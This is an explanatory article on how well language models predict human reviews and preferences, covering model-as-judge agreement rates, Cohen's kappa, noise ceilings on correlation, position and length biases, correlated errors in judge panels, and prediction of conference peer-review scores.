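# How well language models predict human reviews and preferences

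## What does it mean for a model to predict a human judgement?

To predict a human judgement is to say in advance how a person or group will rate something, choose between things or act on them. Editors and market researchers have long done this for a living. Companies and researchers now give the same task to large language models, programs that learn from very large bodies of text to continue a text or answer a question. They do so mostly because it costs less. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives the slowness and expense of human evaluation as the reason for trying models instead.

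Suppose an online shop sells running shoes on a long product page with a sizing table and customers' photographs. A designer drafts a replacement with one large picture, a countdown clock and a button. Before any customer sees the draft, she shows both pages to a model, which scores the old page 6 out of 10 and the draft 8. Whether the scores are correct depends on what the shop wanted to find out, which could be any of at least six things.

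### Six targets

Suppose five reviewers each give the old page a 6. Three of them give the draft a 7, and the other two, who dislike the clock, give it a 2. The shop also runs an A/B test, which shows each visitor one of the two pages at random and compares what visitors do. More visitors buy from the draft. The two pages then compare as follows.

| Target | How the shop would find it out | Which page leads |
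|---|---|---|
| One reviewer's score | Ask that reviewer | The draft for three reviewers, the old page for two |
| The average of many scores | Take the mean of the five | The old page, 6 to 5 |
| A group's vote | Have each reviewer name one page | The draft, 3 to 2 |
| A user's action | Count purchases in the A/B test | The draft |
| Stated preference: what people say they want | Survey the visitors | The old page, if they ask for sizing details |
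| Considered preference: what people would want after reflection and with the relevant information | No direct method | The old page, if buyers learn that the clock restarts every night; the draft, if they learn that the sizing table misled them |

The average and the vote disagree even though they summarize the same opinions, because only the average reflects how strongly the two objectors felt. Purchases are evidence of revealed preference, meaning what people's choices suggest they want. People still disagree about how anyone could establish a considered preference.

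*No Note Is an Island* (2026), a study of crowdsourced fact-checking, found almost no correlation (−0.006) between the rated quality of contributions and the engagement they drew. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rose together perfectly, and 0 that they had no tendency to rise or fall together. Three of the four language models nevertheless predicted a link, with correlations between their quality and engagement predictions of 0.316 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.274 for Gemini 3.1 and 0.229 for DeepSeek V4.1. A model that predicts more engagement for better work will predict users' actions poorly in data like these, even if it predicts reviewers' scores well.

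### Three ways of asking

The designer asked which page was better, which made the model a model judge. A model judge rates an item or says which of two is better, in response to a question that mentions no audience. Zheng and colleagues described the main variants. In pairwise comparison, the judge chooses between two answers or declares a tie. It can also score a single answer, and for either task it can be given a reference solution. Pairwise comparison becomes laborious with many items, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of items. Single scores avoid that problem, but they can miss small differences and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model is replaced.

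She could instead have asked which page the shop's visitors would prefer. This is audience prediction, in which the model predicts how a named group will judge, regardless of how the model itself would rate the pages. The group may be a single person. A prompt in *EpiPersona* (2026) gives the model a profile of one user's preferences and tells it to name the response that this user would more likely prefer. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) puts an evaluator's past judgements in the prompt. The model first predicts whether that evaluator will have a preference and, if so, then predicts which option they will prefer.

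The remaining way is to use a simulated user, a language model instructed to act and answer as a user would. In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), for example, each simulated audience member has one of 20 written personas, reads two competing messages, writes down its thoughts on each and then picks one. A simulated user can also click through a live web page, but this costs more. Dooskin's *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), a company paper about the company's own product, puts the cost at about two cents for judging a pair of web pages from screenshots and about $1.25 for sending an agent through a browser.

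The wording of the prompt affects the result, and more detail about the audience does not always help. *Do Synthetic Personas Predict Real Audience Response?* (Maiorano, 2026) had two models score headlines from the news site Upworthy, once as a panel of ten demographic personas and once as a generic reader, with thirty scores per headline either way. The generic reader's scores identified the headline that had actually won 54.8% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 61.7% with GPT-4.1, compared with 39.1% and 42.0% for the panel's. Maiorano limits the finding to this panel and this exploratory selection of headlines, and the Upworthy archive documents a period when the random assignment of readers may have failed.

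### Agreement and correlation

The simplest measure of how well a model predicts human verdicts is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. This rate depends heavily on how ties are treated.

Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4, then a leading model, with human experts on pairs of chatbot answers. When ties were included, GPT-4 and the experts agreed on 66% of votes for the first turn of a conversation, compared with 33% for random verdicts. Among votes where both picked a winner, they agreed on 85%, compared with 50% for random verdicts. The second figure is higher partly because guessing is easier with two options than with three, and partly because excluding ties removed the hard cases, which cut the number of votes from 1,343 to 859.

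A looser rule counts a tie as agreeing with any verdict, so a judge that always answered "tie" would agree perfectly with everybody. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025) applied both a strict and a loose rule to two model judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. In one comparison, switching to the loose rule raised their agreement from 30.5% to 86.5% on the same verdicts. Judges also differ in how often they call a tie. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 did so on only 4.25% of single-turn queries, which led to more outright reversals of the human choice. An agreement rate is therefore hard to interpret without its tie rule.

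For scores on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Rank correlation uses only the order of the scores. Spearman's correlates the items' positions in the two rankings. Kendall's compares the number of pairs of items that the two rankings put in the same order with the number they put in opposite orders. Rank correlation suits a shop that has ten drafts and wants to know which to test first.

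Correlation cannot detect a judge that is uniformly harsh. If a model marks every essay two points below the human mark, the essays stay in the same order and the correlation is 1. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that consistently scores 0.3 below people on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with them is 0.95, but its chance-corrected agreement is only 0.45. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore adds the mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the model's mark and the human one. It also checks agreement on pass or fail separately, since a judge whose marks correlate well with human marks over the whole scale can still disagree with people about which answers pass.

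### Cohen's kappa on 33 page tests

Chance-corrected agreement usually means Cohen's kappa. The formula is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement rate and pₑ the rate that chance would produce. To get pₑ, one takes for each possible verdict the share of items to which the first judge gives it, multiplies by the share to which the second judge gives it, and adds up the products. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would give; it falls below 0 when the judges agree less than that.

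Dooskin reports a case that shows why the correction matters. Of 33 A/B tests of web pages, the new version had won 31. A model judge, looking at screenshots, had called them like this:

| | New version won | Old version won | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge picked the new version | 25 | 2 | 27 |
| Judge picked the old version | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Total | 31 | 2 | 33 |

The judge was right 25 times out of 33, so pₒ = 0.758. An accuracy of 75.8% sounds respectable until one notices that a rule of always picking the new version would have scored 31 out of 33, or 93.9%. For the chance term, the judge picked the new version in 27/33 of cases and the new version won in 31/33; the corresponding shares for the old version are 6/33 and 2/33. Hence

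pₑ = (27/33 × 31/33) + (6/33 × 2/33) = 0.769 + 0.011 = 0.780

κ = (0.758 − 0.780) / (1 − 0.780) = −0.10

Randomly reassigning the judge's 33 verdicts among the tests would, on average, have agreed slightly more often with the test results than the judge did. Always picking the new version gets a kappa of exactly 0, because its observed agreement and its chance agreement are both 93.9%. This rule is accurate, but the shop can't use it to find out which tests are the exceptions.

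The kappa of −0.10 is uncertain because the old version won only twice. If the judge had identified one of those two wins, kappa would have been about +0.14. Dooskin gives a 95% interval from −0.20 to 0.00 and classifies the test as inconclusive.

Lopsided data can also make kappa look unfairly low. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people rated legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights, and nearly every rating was at the top of the scale. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.09 to 0.14, because when almost all ratings are high, most matches are expected by chance. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a milder case in which one dataset had a raw agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59. It is safer to report both raw agreement and kappa, along with how often each verdict occurred.

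When verdicts have an order, such as marks from 1 to 5, plain kappa counts every disagreement equally, whatever its size. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) therefore uses a quadratic-weighted kappa, whose penalty grows with the square of the distance, so missing by two levels counts four times as much as missing by one.

### The human baseline

To decide whether a model's kappa is good, researchers usually compare it with the human baseline, which is how much people agree with one another on the same items. In *DeepSurvey* (2026), a study of machine-written literature surveys, the model judge reached a mean kappa of 0.646 with human experts, close to the 0.696 that the experts reached among themselves. A judge that answered at random scored about zero. Han and colleagues had people check answers against a known correct answer, which is easier to agree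 on, and found a human baseline of 0.801, well above what a judge with a kappa of 0.65 would reach.

A model can exceed the human baseline without judging better than people do. On first-turn votes without ties, GPT-4 agreed with experts 85% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 81% of the time. If 80% of people prefer answer A to answer B, two people drawn at random will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), but a judge that always picks A will agree with a random person 80% of the time. Such a judge is useful for predicting a group's vote, but less useful for predicting what the minority will do.

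### Why noisy ratings cap the correlation

People's scores depend partly on chance. Five other reviewers would have given the shoe page a different average, and no model can predict which five will review it. Even a perfect predictor will therefore have a correlation below 1 with the observed scores.

How much less follows from a short derivation. Let Y be the average score that an item received, and T the average it would receive from an endless supply of similar raters. Then Y = T + E, where E is noise unrelated to T. The best possible prediction is T itself. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and Y is just the variance of T, and so

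corr(T, Y) = Var(T) / √(Var(T) × Var(Y)) = √(Var(T) / Var(Y))

The ratio under the last root is the reliability of the scores, which is the share of their variation that is not noise, so the cap is the square root of the reliability.

*Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) estimates the cap when items have unequal numbers of ratings. The method first computes the variance of the items' average scores. It then estimates the noise in each average by dividing the variance of that item's individual ratings by the number of ratings. Subtracting the mean of these noise terms from the variance of the average scores gives an estimate of Var(T). Cumlin advises using at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. The estimate can be checked, because the square of the cap should equal the correlation between two separate rounds of rating. Cumlin simulated two rounds by splitting existing ratings in half.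 The predicted and actual correlations were both 0.800 for a set of speech clips. For a set of films, the predicted correlation was 0.710 and the actual correlation was 0.701.

More raters raise the cap. If R₁ is the reliability of a single rating, the average of n ratings has a reliability of

Rₙ = nR₁ / (1 + (n − 1)R₁)

In one condition of *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of how people and models represent meaning, two individual raters would correlate at only 0.245. By the formula, the average of eight raters has a reliability of 0.72, which caps a model's correlation with that average at 0.85. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) estimated that the cap for ratings of how safe a street looks rises from 0.366 with one rating per image to 0.780 with ten and 0.870 with twenty.

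To correct for the noise, one divides the observed correlation by the cap:

corrected r = observed r / √R

The street-safety model correlated with the human ratings at 0.262. Noise in those ratings capped the correlation at 0.737, so the corrected value is 0.262 / 0.737 = 0.355. Most of the shortfall comes from the model, and a little from the noise. Cumlin compares a speech-quality model's correlation with its cap to find where the model is weak. Over all clips, the model reached 0.873 against a cap of 0.954. On clean recordings it fell to 0.621, but the cap also fell, to 0.816, so part of the drop came from the ratings rather than the model.

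If the model's scores vary between versions or runs, they add noise too. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for both human and model noise by setting the cap to the square root of the product of human and model reliability.

The correction is easy to misuse. It estimates how well the model would match noise-free scores, which nobody has observed, and the corrected figure is too high if reliability is underestimated. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) had this problem with personality scales of only two questions. The standard formula tends to underestimate the reliability of such short scales, so the correction raised the correlations too much.

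The cap can be much higher than the level a typical human rater reaches. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), 80 trained raters scored the fluency of language learners. Their average had a reliability of 0.979, which put the cap at 0.99, but one trained rater typically correlated with the consensus at only 0.62. A model at 0.75 would beat the typical rater and still be far below the cap.

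### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if it gives the same verdict when repeated, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The noise correction deals only with reliability. If all five reviewers dislike countdown clocks, the formula counts that dislike as part of the true score, and adding more reviewers who share it will not remove it.

A model judge can be consistent without being accurate. On the 31 tests that an earlier run had also called, the judge in the worked example repeated every verdict, but its kappa against the real winners was −0.10, slightly worse than chance. Agreement among several models doesn't guarantee accuracy either. The three model judges in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* agreed with one another far more than the human annotators did, but the one that best followed the human ranking reached a rank correlation of only 0.33.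 *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve people with six models using an intraclass correlation, which also penalises scores that are consistently higher or lower. On a scale from 0 to 5, the reliability of the average score was 0.957 for the human panel and 0.944 for the models. Agreement between the two averages was lower, at 0.853 over all tasks and 0.517 on open-ended chatbot answers.

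## How closely do model judges agree with people on everyday answers?

How closely a model judge agrees with people depends on the kind of answer it judges and on how the researcher sets it up.

### Setting up a judge

The researcher first writes a prompt containing the user's question, the answer or answers to judge, and instructions, which usually include a rubric (a written list of criteria). Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, asked two small models to score answers from 0 to 100 for correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and any constraints on the writing, and told them what each fifth of the scale meant. Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, reused the instructions given to human raters where these survived, and told the model to reply only with one of the allowed verdicts. They also tried asking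 for step-by-step reasoning, adding worked examples and rewording the prompt, but none of these changes consistently improved agreement.

A pairwise comparison also has to put one answer first. In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied where an advertisement should go in a chatbot's answer. They gave the judge a prompt containing a conversation and two versions of the same answer, A and B, with the advertisement in different places. The prompt included six questions, such as which version reads more smoothly and which the judge prefers overall. The judge had to answer each question with A, B or Tie in a fixed, machine-readable format, choosing Tie when uncertain.

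The researcher then swaps the two versions and runs the judge again. A judge that chose A the first time should now choose B, because the text it preferred is now B. If it chooses A both times, its choice depends on the order.

Models usually generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can also produce different verdicts. Tiwari therefore ran each judge three times on every answer and averaged the scores. Another option is to ask several models and take the most common verdict. Ai and colleagues did this with eight models and recorded a tie whenever two verdicts shared first place.

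### From MT-Bench to JUDGE-BENCH

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, excluding ties, on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with a follow-up turn. This is the best-known result in favour of model judges, and later papers often cite it as a reason to use them.

Bavaresco and colleagues tested whether such agreement extends to other tasks. They ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, their collection of 20 existing datasets, which together contain over 70,000 human-rated items. The table gives some results for GPT-4o, which ranked first in several of the evaluations. The last column is the human baseline, estimated here as the agreement between one rater and the combined verdict of all raters.

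| What was judged | Measure | GPT-4o with people | One person with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | Rank correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| Factual consistency of summaries | Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| News summaries | Rank correlation | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Replies in topical conversations | Rank correlation | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-990) | Cohen's kappa | −0.24 | 0.27 |

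GPT-4o beat the human baseline on recipes, came close to it on both kinds of summary, and fell far short of it on conversation. Across all the datasets, it averaged a kappa of 0.28 and a rank correlation of 0.50. Llama-3.1-70B, a model that anyone can download, had the same average kappa.

Refusals don't explain the negative kappa for safety. Models sometimes refused to judge sensitive material. Bavaresco and colleagues replaced invalid replies with random verdicts, which pull kappa towards zero rather than well below it.

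All the models correlated better with non-experts than with experts on graded ratings. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts may rely more on surface features, which models also pick up, but they call this speculative. The experts and non-experts rated different datasets, so the tasks may account for some of the difference.

These judges date from 2024. Tests of newer models, described below, still find large gaps on tasks such as code editing and ad placement. Because the tasks differ, those tests can't show how much judges have improved since.

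### Consistent scores and human scores

Tiwari's experiment shows that model judges can score consistently and still agree only weakly with people. Nine people scored 300 answers written by a small version of GPT-2, an early language model. Two model judges, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, then scored each answer three times. LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were 0.275 and 0.340, respectively.

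Noise in the human scores can't explain this, because the nine people's scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967. Part of the error was leniency, with LLaMA scoring answers 23 points too high on average and Qwen 9.5 points too high. But leniency alone wouldn't have lowered the correlation, so the judges must also have ranked the answers differently from people. Both judges are small and the answers came from a very weak model, so the figures are weak evidence about leading judges. Averaging repeated runs helped little here because the runs hardly varied.

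Pooling results across tasks can also make model judges look more reliable than they are on some of those tasks. The reliability of 0.944 that Li and colleagues found for their models' average score pools six benchmarks (standard sets of test items). Reliability was 0.969 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0.963 for judging toxicity, but only 0.573 for summaries and 0.632 for MT-Bench. The human panel remained reliable on summaries and MT-Bench, at 0.930 and 0.899.

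### Errors that lean one way

**Answer order.** The eight leading models tested by Ai and colleagues failed the swap test on 31.4% of comparisons on average. Grok 4.1 had the lowest failure rate, at 24.4%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest, at 44%. When asked for an overall preference, six of the eight chose the version shown second more often, while Llama 4 Maverick chose the first more often. When the human annotators picked a winner, they chose the first version 51% of the time.

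A judge can fail the swap test without favoring either position. GPT-5.4 had no clear preference, yet its overall verdict failed the test on 13% of comparisons when the advertisement carried a "Sponsored" label and on 23% when it did not. Some of these failures are probably close calls where the verdict would also have changed on a rerun in the same order, so the failure rate reflects general instability as well as any preference for one position.

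In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026), 151 people and three leading models, acting as judges, rated how 25 models behave. The judges' verbosity ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for the people's. This suggests that the judges, unlike the people, equated verbosity with length.

However, much of the difference may be noise. Contreras estimates the reliability of the human verbosity ratings at 0.31, which caps their correlation with anything else at 0.56. Dividing 0.44 by that cap gives 0.79, not far below the judges' figure. The reliability estimate is uncertain with only 25 models, so the corrected value is rough.

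Favouring longer answers is also not always a mistake. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 public datasets of paired answers. The preferred answers tended to be wordier in one dataset and less wordy in another, so a fixed penalty for length would reduce agreement with the labels in the first and improve it in the second.

Li and colleagues, citing work from 2024, say that model judges give their own output unnaturally high scores. This effect is hard to isolate, because a strong model's answer may deserve its high score. Bavaresco and colleagues found that all their models agreed with people better on human-written text than on machine-written text, which the researchers took as a sign of bias towards machine output. But the two kinds of text came from different tasks, and lower agreement doesn't show that the judges scored machine text too generously.

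Contreras measured a related effect without letting any judge rate models from its own developer. The 25 rated models also answered a questionnaire about their own behaviour. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to the user and engaging with the request, their answers correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only at 0.18 with people's ratings. The models' answers and the judges' ratings may therefore reflect a similar standard of helpfulness, which people only partly share. The difference was barely significant (p = 0.042) in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons, and Contreras treats it as suggestive.

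**Grading scale.** Li and colleagues had the same people and models score the same 150 items on three scales. Agreement between the human and model averages was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on the 0–10 scale and 0.840 on the 0–100 scale. Some tasks showed larger changes. Between the 0–5 and 0–10 scales, agreement fell from 0.565 to 0.404 on questions that invite common misconceptions, but rose from 0.517 to 0.570 on MT-Bench. Each task had only 25 items, so the best scale for any one task remains uncertain.

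The scale matters partly because a model can judge the same answer differently when the scale changes. After Li and colleagues converted all the scores to a common range, the average agreement between each model's scores on the three scales was 0.949 for toxicity but only 0.740 for MT-Bench. Scores for open-ended answers are therefore hard to compare across studies that use different scales.

### What developers value in code

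Judges can also weigh the qualities of an answer differently from people. In *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026) built TRACE, a method for measuring these weights. They used about 500 choices that users had made between two models' suggestions in each of three settings: code completion in an editor, edits to highlighted code, and chat about programming.

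TRACE first records which suggestion each of 13 judges prefers. A language model then lists concrete differences between the paired suggestions, human annotators add their own criteria, and a model merges the two lists into a rubric. For every pair, a model marks which suggestion better satisfies each rubric item, or marks them equal. Finally, the researchers fit one logistic regression to the users' choices and one to each judge's, and compare the weights, which estimate how strongly each item predicts a choice.

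Eight rubric items received significantly different weights from judges and users:

- In code completion, judges gave too much weight to whether the code was functional and logical, and too little to whether it was explicit and clear.
- In edits, they again gave too little weight to explicit, clear code.
- In chat, they favoured longer explanations while people favoured shorter ones. They also gave too little weight to detail specific to the user's problem.

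In one completion, a function had to count, for each day, how many consecutive earlier days had a stock price no higher than that day's. One suggestion explicitly wrote out the first day's result and started the loop on the second day, while the other, more compact one covered every day in a single loop. The developer chose the explicit version, but of the eight judges whose verdict stayed the same when the order of the suggestions was swapped, five chose the compact one. Mittal and colleagues suggest that clarity may depend on factors such as a team's conventions, which the developer knows but the judge has no access to.

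The weights are approximate because a language model labeled which suggestion satisfied each item. If it mislabeled clarity, for example, the error would affect both the human and the judge regressions. The regressions also leave out interactions between qualities, such as clarity mattering more in long functions.

The judges' overall accuracy was modest. The best judge in each setting matched the user's choice 68.1% of the time in completion, 67.4% in chat and 56.1% in edits, where guessing would give 50%. These figures include only verdicts that stayed the same after the swap. When the verdicts that changed were included, the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4, the best judge of completions, fell from 68.1% to 55.6%.

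As a human baseline, other annotators looked at 30 examples per setting, and their majority choice matched the original user's on 83.3% of completions, 70.0% of chats and 66.7% of edits. At this sample size, a figure of 70% has a margin of error of roughly 16 points, so the annotators' lead looks substantial in completion but is uncertain in the other settings.

In a much larger comparison of models, Cao and colleagues also found that judges often agree on which answer has more of a quality even when they disagree on which answer is better. They asked 21 judges to compare 50,013 pairs of answers, both overall and on 87 attributes such as specificity. After they excluded two judges with a severe order bias, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons. For example, all 19 remaining judges found one home-workout plan more specific than another,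 but they split 8 to 11 on which plan was better.

This average excludes attribute verdicts that were unclear or changed with the order of the answers, and agreement was weaker on some important attributes. When judges chose different winners, they agreed on factual accuracy in 64.2% of comparisons and on the correctness of the final answer in 66.0%. Judges therefore disagree partly because they weigh attributes differently and partly because they disagree about facts.

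### Adding more judges

Several judges voting together may be more reliable than one, so Ai and colleagues tested this on their advertisements. They also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on part of the human preference data. The table shows how often each judge matched the human verdict on conversations held back from training. Guessing evenly among A, B and Tie would match about a third of the time.

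| Judge | "Sponsored" label shown | No label |
|---|---|---|
| Best single leading model | 48.1% | 50.3% |
| Majority vote of eight leading models | 47.9% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3-8B before training | 40.3% | 36.5% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 50.5% | 55.8% |

The vote did no better than the best single model, but training took Qwen3-8B from below all eight leading models to above them. Without a label, the trained Qwen3-8B's advantage over GPT-5.4 came entirely from ties. It identified 52.5% of the cases where people had no preference, while GPT-5.4 identified only 3.3%, even though it was instructed to choose Tie when uncertain. GPT-5.4 was slightly more accurate where people did pick a version. Training thus taught the small model how often people have no preference.

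The vote failed partly because the models resemble one another. Five of the eight (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.1 and Kimi K3) agreed more among themselves than with the other three. On labelled advertisements, the average kappa was 0.50 for pairs within the group of five and 0.34 for pairs of one model from the five and one from the other three. Accurate judges would also agree with one another, but most of these judges shared a specific error. When the advertisement had no label, people liked it best late in the answer, while seven of the eight models judged it best after the end, so a majority vote keeps that preference.

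Voting improves accuracy when judges make their mistakes independently. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time, because five or more judges are rarely wrong on the same item. If all nine make the same mistakes, the majority will be right 70% of the time, the same as a single judge.

Real panels fall between these extremes. Let σ² be the variance of one judge's error, k the number of judges and ρ the average correlation between two judges' errors. The variance of the panel's average error is

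(σ² / k) × (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The panel is therefore worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the panel in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), ρ was 0.391, which gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18. As k grows, the value approaches 1/ρ, or about 2.6. Even a hundred more judges of the same kind would not take this panel past that limit.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. In half of these cases, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", which was the correct label for only 16.5% of items. Some of the 51 items may have had doubtful reference labels, which would make correct judges look wrong.

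*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a lower correlation of 0.206 among ten judges, so even a unanimous verdict from all ten carries only as much evidence as about 3.5 independent judges would. A significance test that treats the ten votes as independent understates the variance of their average by a factor of about 2.85, which can make a chance result look significant. Choosing judges from different model families, or varying the prompt style or training seed, did not eliminate the shared errors.

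A panel of different models may still be better than repeated runs of one model. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that scores for emotional-support conversations varied about 15 times as much between judges as between two runs of the same judge. Averaging scores from different judges can reduce that variation, but it won't remove any bias they share.

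Reference labels can correct a bias that judges share if the labels come from the people whose preferences matter. Cao and colleagues kept each judge's verdicts on individual attributes fixed and used labelled examples to relearn how much weight each attribute should get. Average agreement with the reference labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain fell from 5.5 to 4.0 points when they left out one dataset whose labels were unusually easy to predict from style. Some of the labels came from AI systems or benchmark rules, so the gain doesn't reflect agreement with people alone.

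### Do judges match people on subjective tasks?

Huang and colleagues, who work at a company, argue that model judges can substitute for people where people disagree too much to provide a standard. They put agreement between human raters of subjective conversation at about 0.45. Their panel of five model judges reached about 0.84, which they describe as at or above the human ceiling.

The comparison gives the models an advantage, because averaging ratings over a panel raises reliability for any kind of rater. Individually, the five model judges reached only 0.47 to 0.63. If 0.45 is the correlation between two individual people, the formula for averaged ratings puts the reliability of five people's average at 0.80, close to the models' 0.84.

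The 0.84 measures how well the models agree with one another. When Huang and colleagues compared the models' scores with human ratings of real support conversations, the correlation was about 0.40, and it fell to 0.15 under a measure that handles ties better. The human ratings were a poor standard, because the supporters rated themselves and mostly gave scores near the top of a five-point scale. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks do not replace a study in which people apply the same rubric.

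The results of Li and colleagues are also evidence that people can provide a stable standard on subjective tasks. On MT-Bench, the average of their twelve human raters had a reliability of 0.899. Applying the formula in reverse gives a reliability of about 0.43 for a single person, close to the figure Huang and colleagues cite, and about 0.22 for a single model. Individual people disagreed a good deal, though less than the models did, but the average of all twelve was stable.

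Model judges match people best where the text itself contains most of what a rater needs. GPT-4o was close to the human baseline on whether a summary was factually consistent and above it on the quality of recipes, which is partly a matter of taste. Li and colleagues, using a scale from 0 to 5, found agreement of 0.905 on sentence similarity, 0.862 on toxicity and 0.891 on moral choices. The judges did much worse on conversation quality, and they had trouble predicting code edits and advertisement placement, where the verdict depends on the reader's situation or patience. However, Ai and colleagues collected only one human verdict per question, so we don't know how often a second person would have agreed with it, and an accuracy of 50% may be closer to the human level than it looks.

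Results on MT-Bench support both sides, but the two tests asked for different things. Zheng and colleagues had judges choose between two answers, and GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time. That figure excludes ties, and with them many close pairs. Li and colleagues had six models score each answer and found a disagreement of 0.517, measured relative to how much the answers differed in quality.

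On MT-Bench, the average human and model scores differed by only 8.5% of the scale. The gap on sentence similarity was larger, at 10.2%, but the agreement was 0.905. The MT-Bench answers were probably so similar in quality that small errors could change their order. A judge that can pick the better of two clearly different chatbot answers may therefore still be unable to rank several good ones as people would.

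## Can a model predict what reviewers will say of a paper or proposal?

Two experts who review the same research often disagree, which limits how well a model, or anyone else, can predict what a reviewer will say.

### How far reviewers agree with one another

Much of the evidence comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference that publishes its reviews. For *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) collected 50 submissions to the 2026 conference, with an average of 3.8 reviews each. The individual scores had a mean of 4.3 out of 10 and a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) of 1.9. The papers' average scores varied less, with a standard deviation of about 1.25, estimated from the separate figures for accepted and rejected papers.

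These two spreads allow a rough estimate of reliability. If T is again a paper's noise-free score, and E is now the noise in a single review, then

Var(T) + Var(E) = 1.9² = 3.61

Var(T) + Var(E) / 3.8 = 1.25² = 1.56

which gives Var(T) = 0.83 and Var(E) = 2.78. Only about 23% of the variation in single scores therefore reflects differences between papers, and the rest depends on who happened to review them. The average of 3.8 reviews has a reliability of about 0.53, so even a perfect predictor would correlate with it at only about 0.73. With 50 papers, all of these figures are approximate.

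Reviewers also raise different criticisms. Fichtl and colleagues used language models to split each review into separate concerns and match them across reviews. On average, a reviewer at ICLR raised 27% of the weaknesses that the other reviewers had found, and a reviewer at the journal *Nature Communications* raised 14%.

People may agree even less about research that nobody has done yet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score short research proposals. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, others who had scored both agreed 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

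### Telling accepted papers from rejected ones

ICLR rejects most submissions, accepts most of the others as posters and picks a few for oral presentation. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) took 100 papers from each group, matched by topic so that a model couldn't tell the groups apart just by favouring popular topics. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each reviewed every paper once, without web access, and gave it a score of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10. The table shows the median scores.

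| | Rejected | Poster | Oral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human average | 4.0 | 5.33 | 6.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 8 | 8 |

All three models scored accepted papers significantly higher than rejected ones, but none significantly separated orals from posters, whereas the human averages did. The comparison favours people somewhat, because an average of several reviews can take values such as 5.33, while each model gave a single score in steps of two. Averaging several reviews from each model might have revealed a small difference. Organisers also choose orals partly for reasons outside the paper, such as the number of slots.

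The usual measure of how often the scores would mislead an editor, which a significant difference between groups doesn't show, is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the probability that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with a tie counting as half. Suppose two accepted papers score 6 and 5, and two rejected papers score 5 and 3. Of the four pairs, the accepted paper scores higher in three and ties in one, so the AUROC is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

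Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance?*, calculated this for 504 ICLR 2026 papers, half of them accepted. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.71, so an editor who used its scores to guess which of two papers was accepted, when only one was, would be wrong roughly three times in ten.

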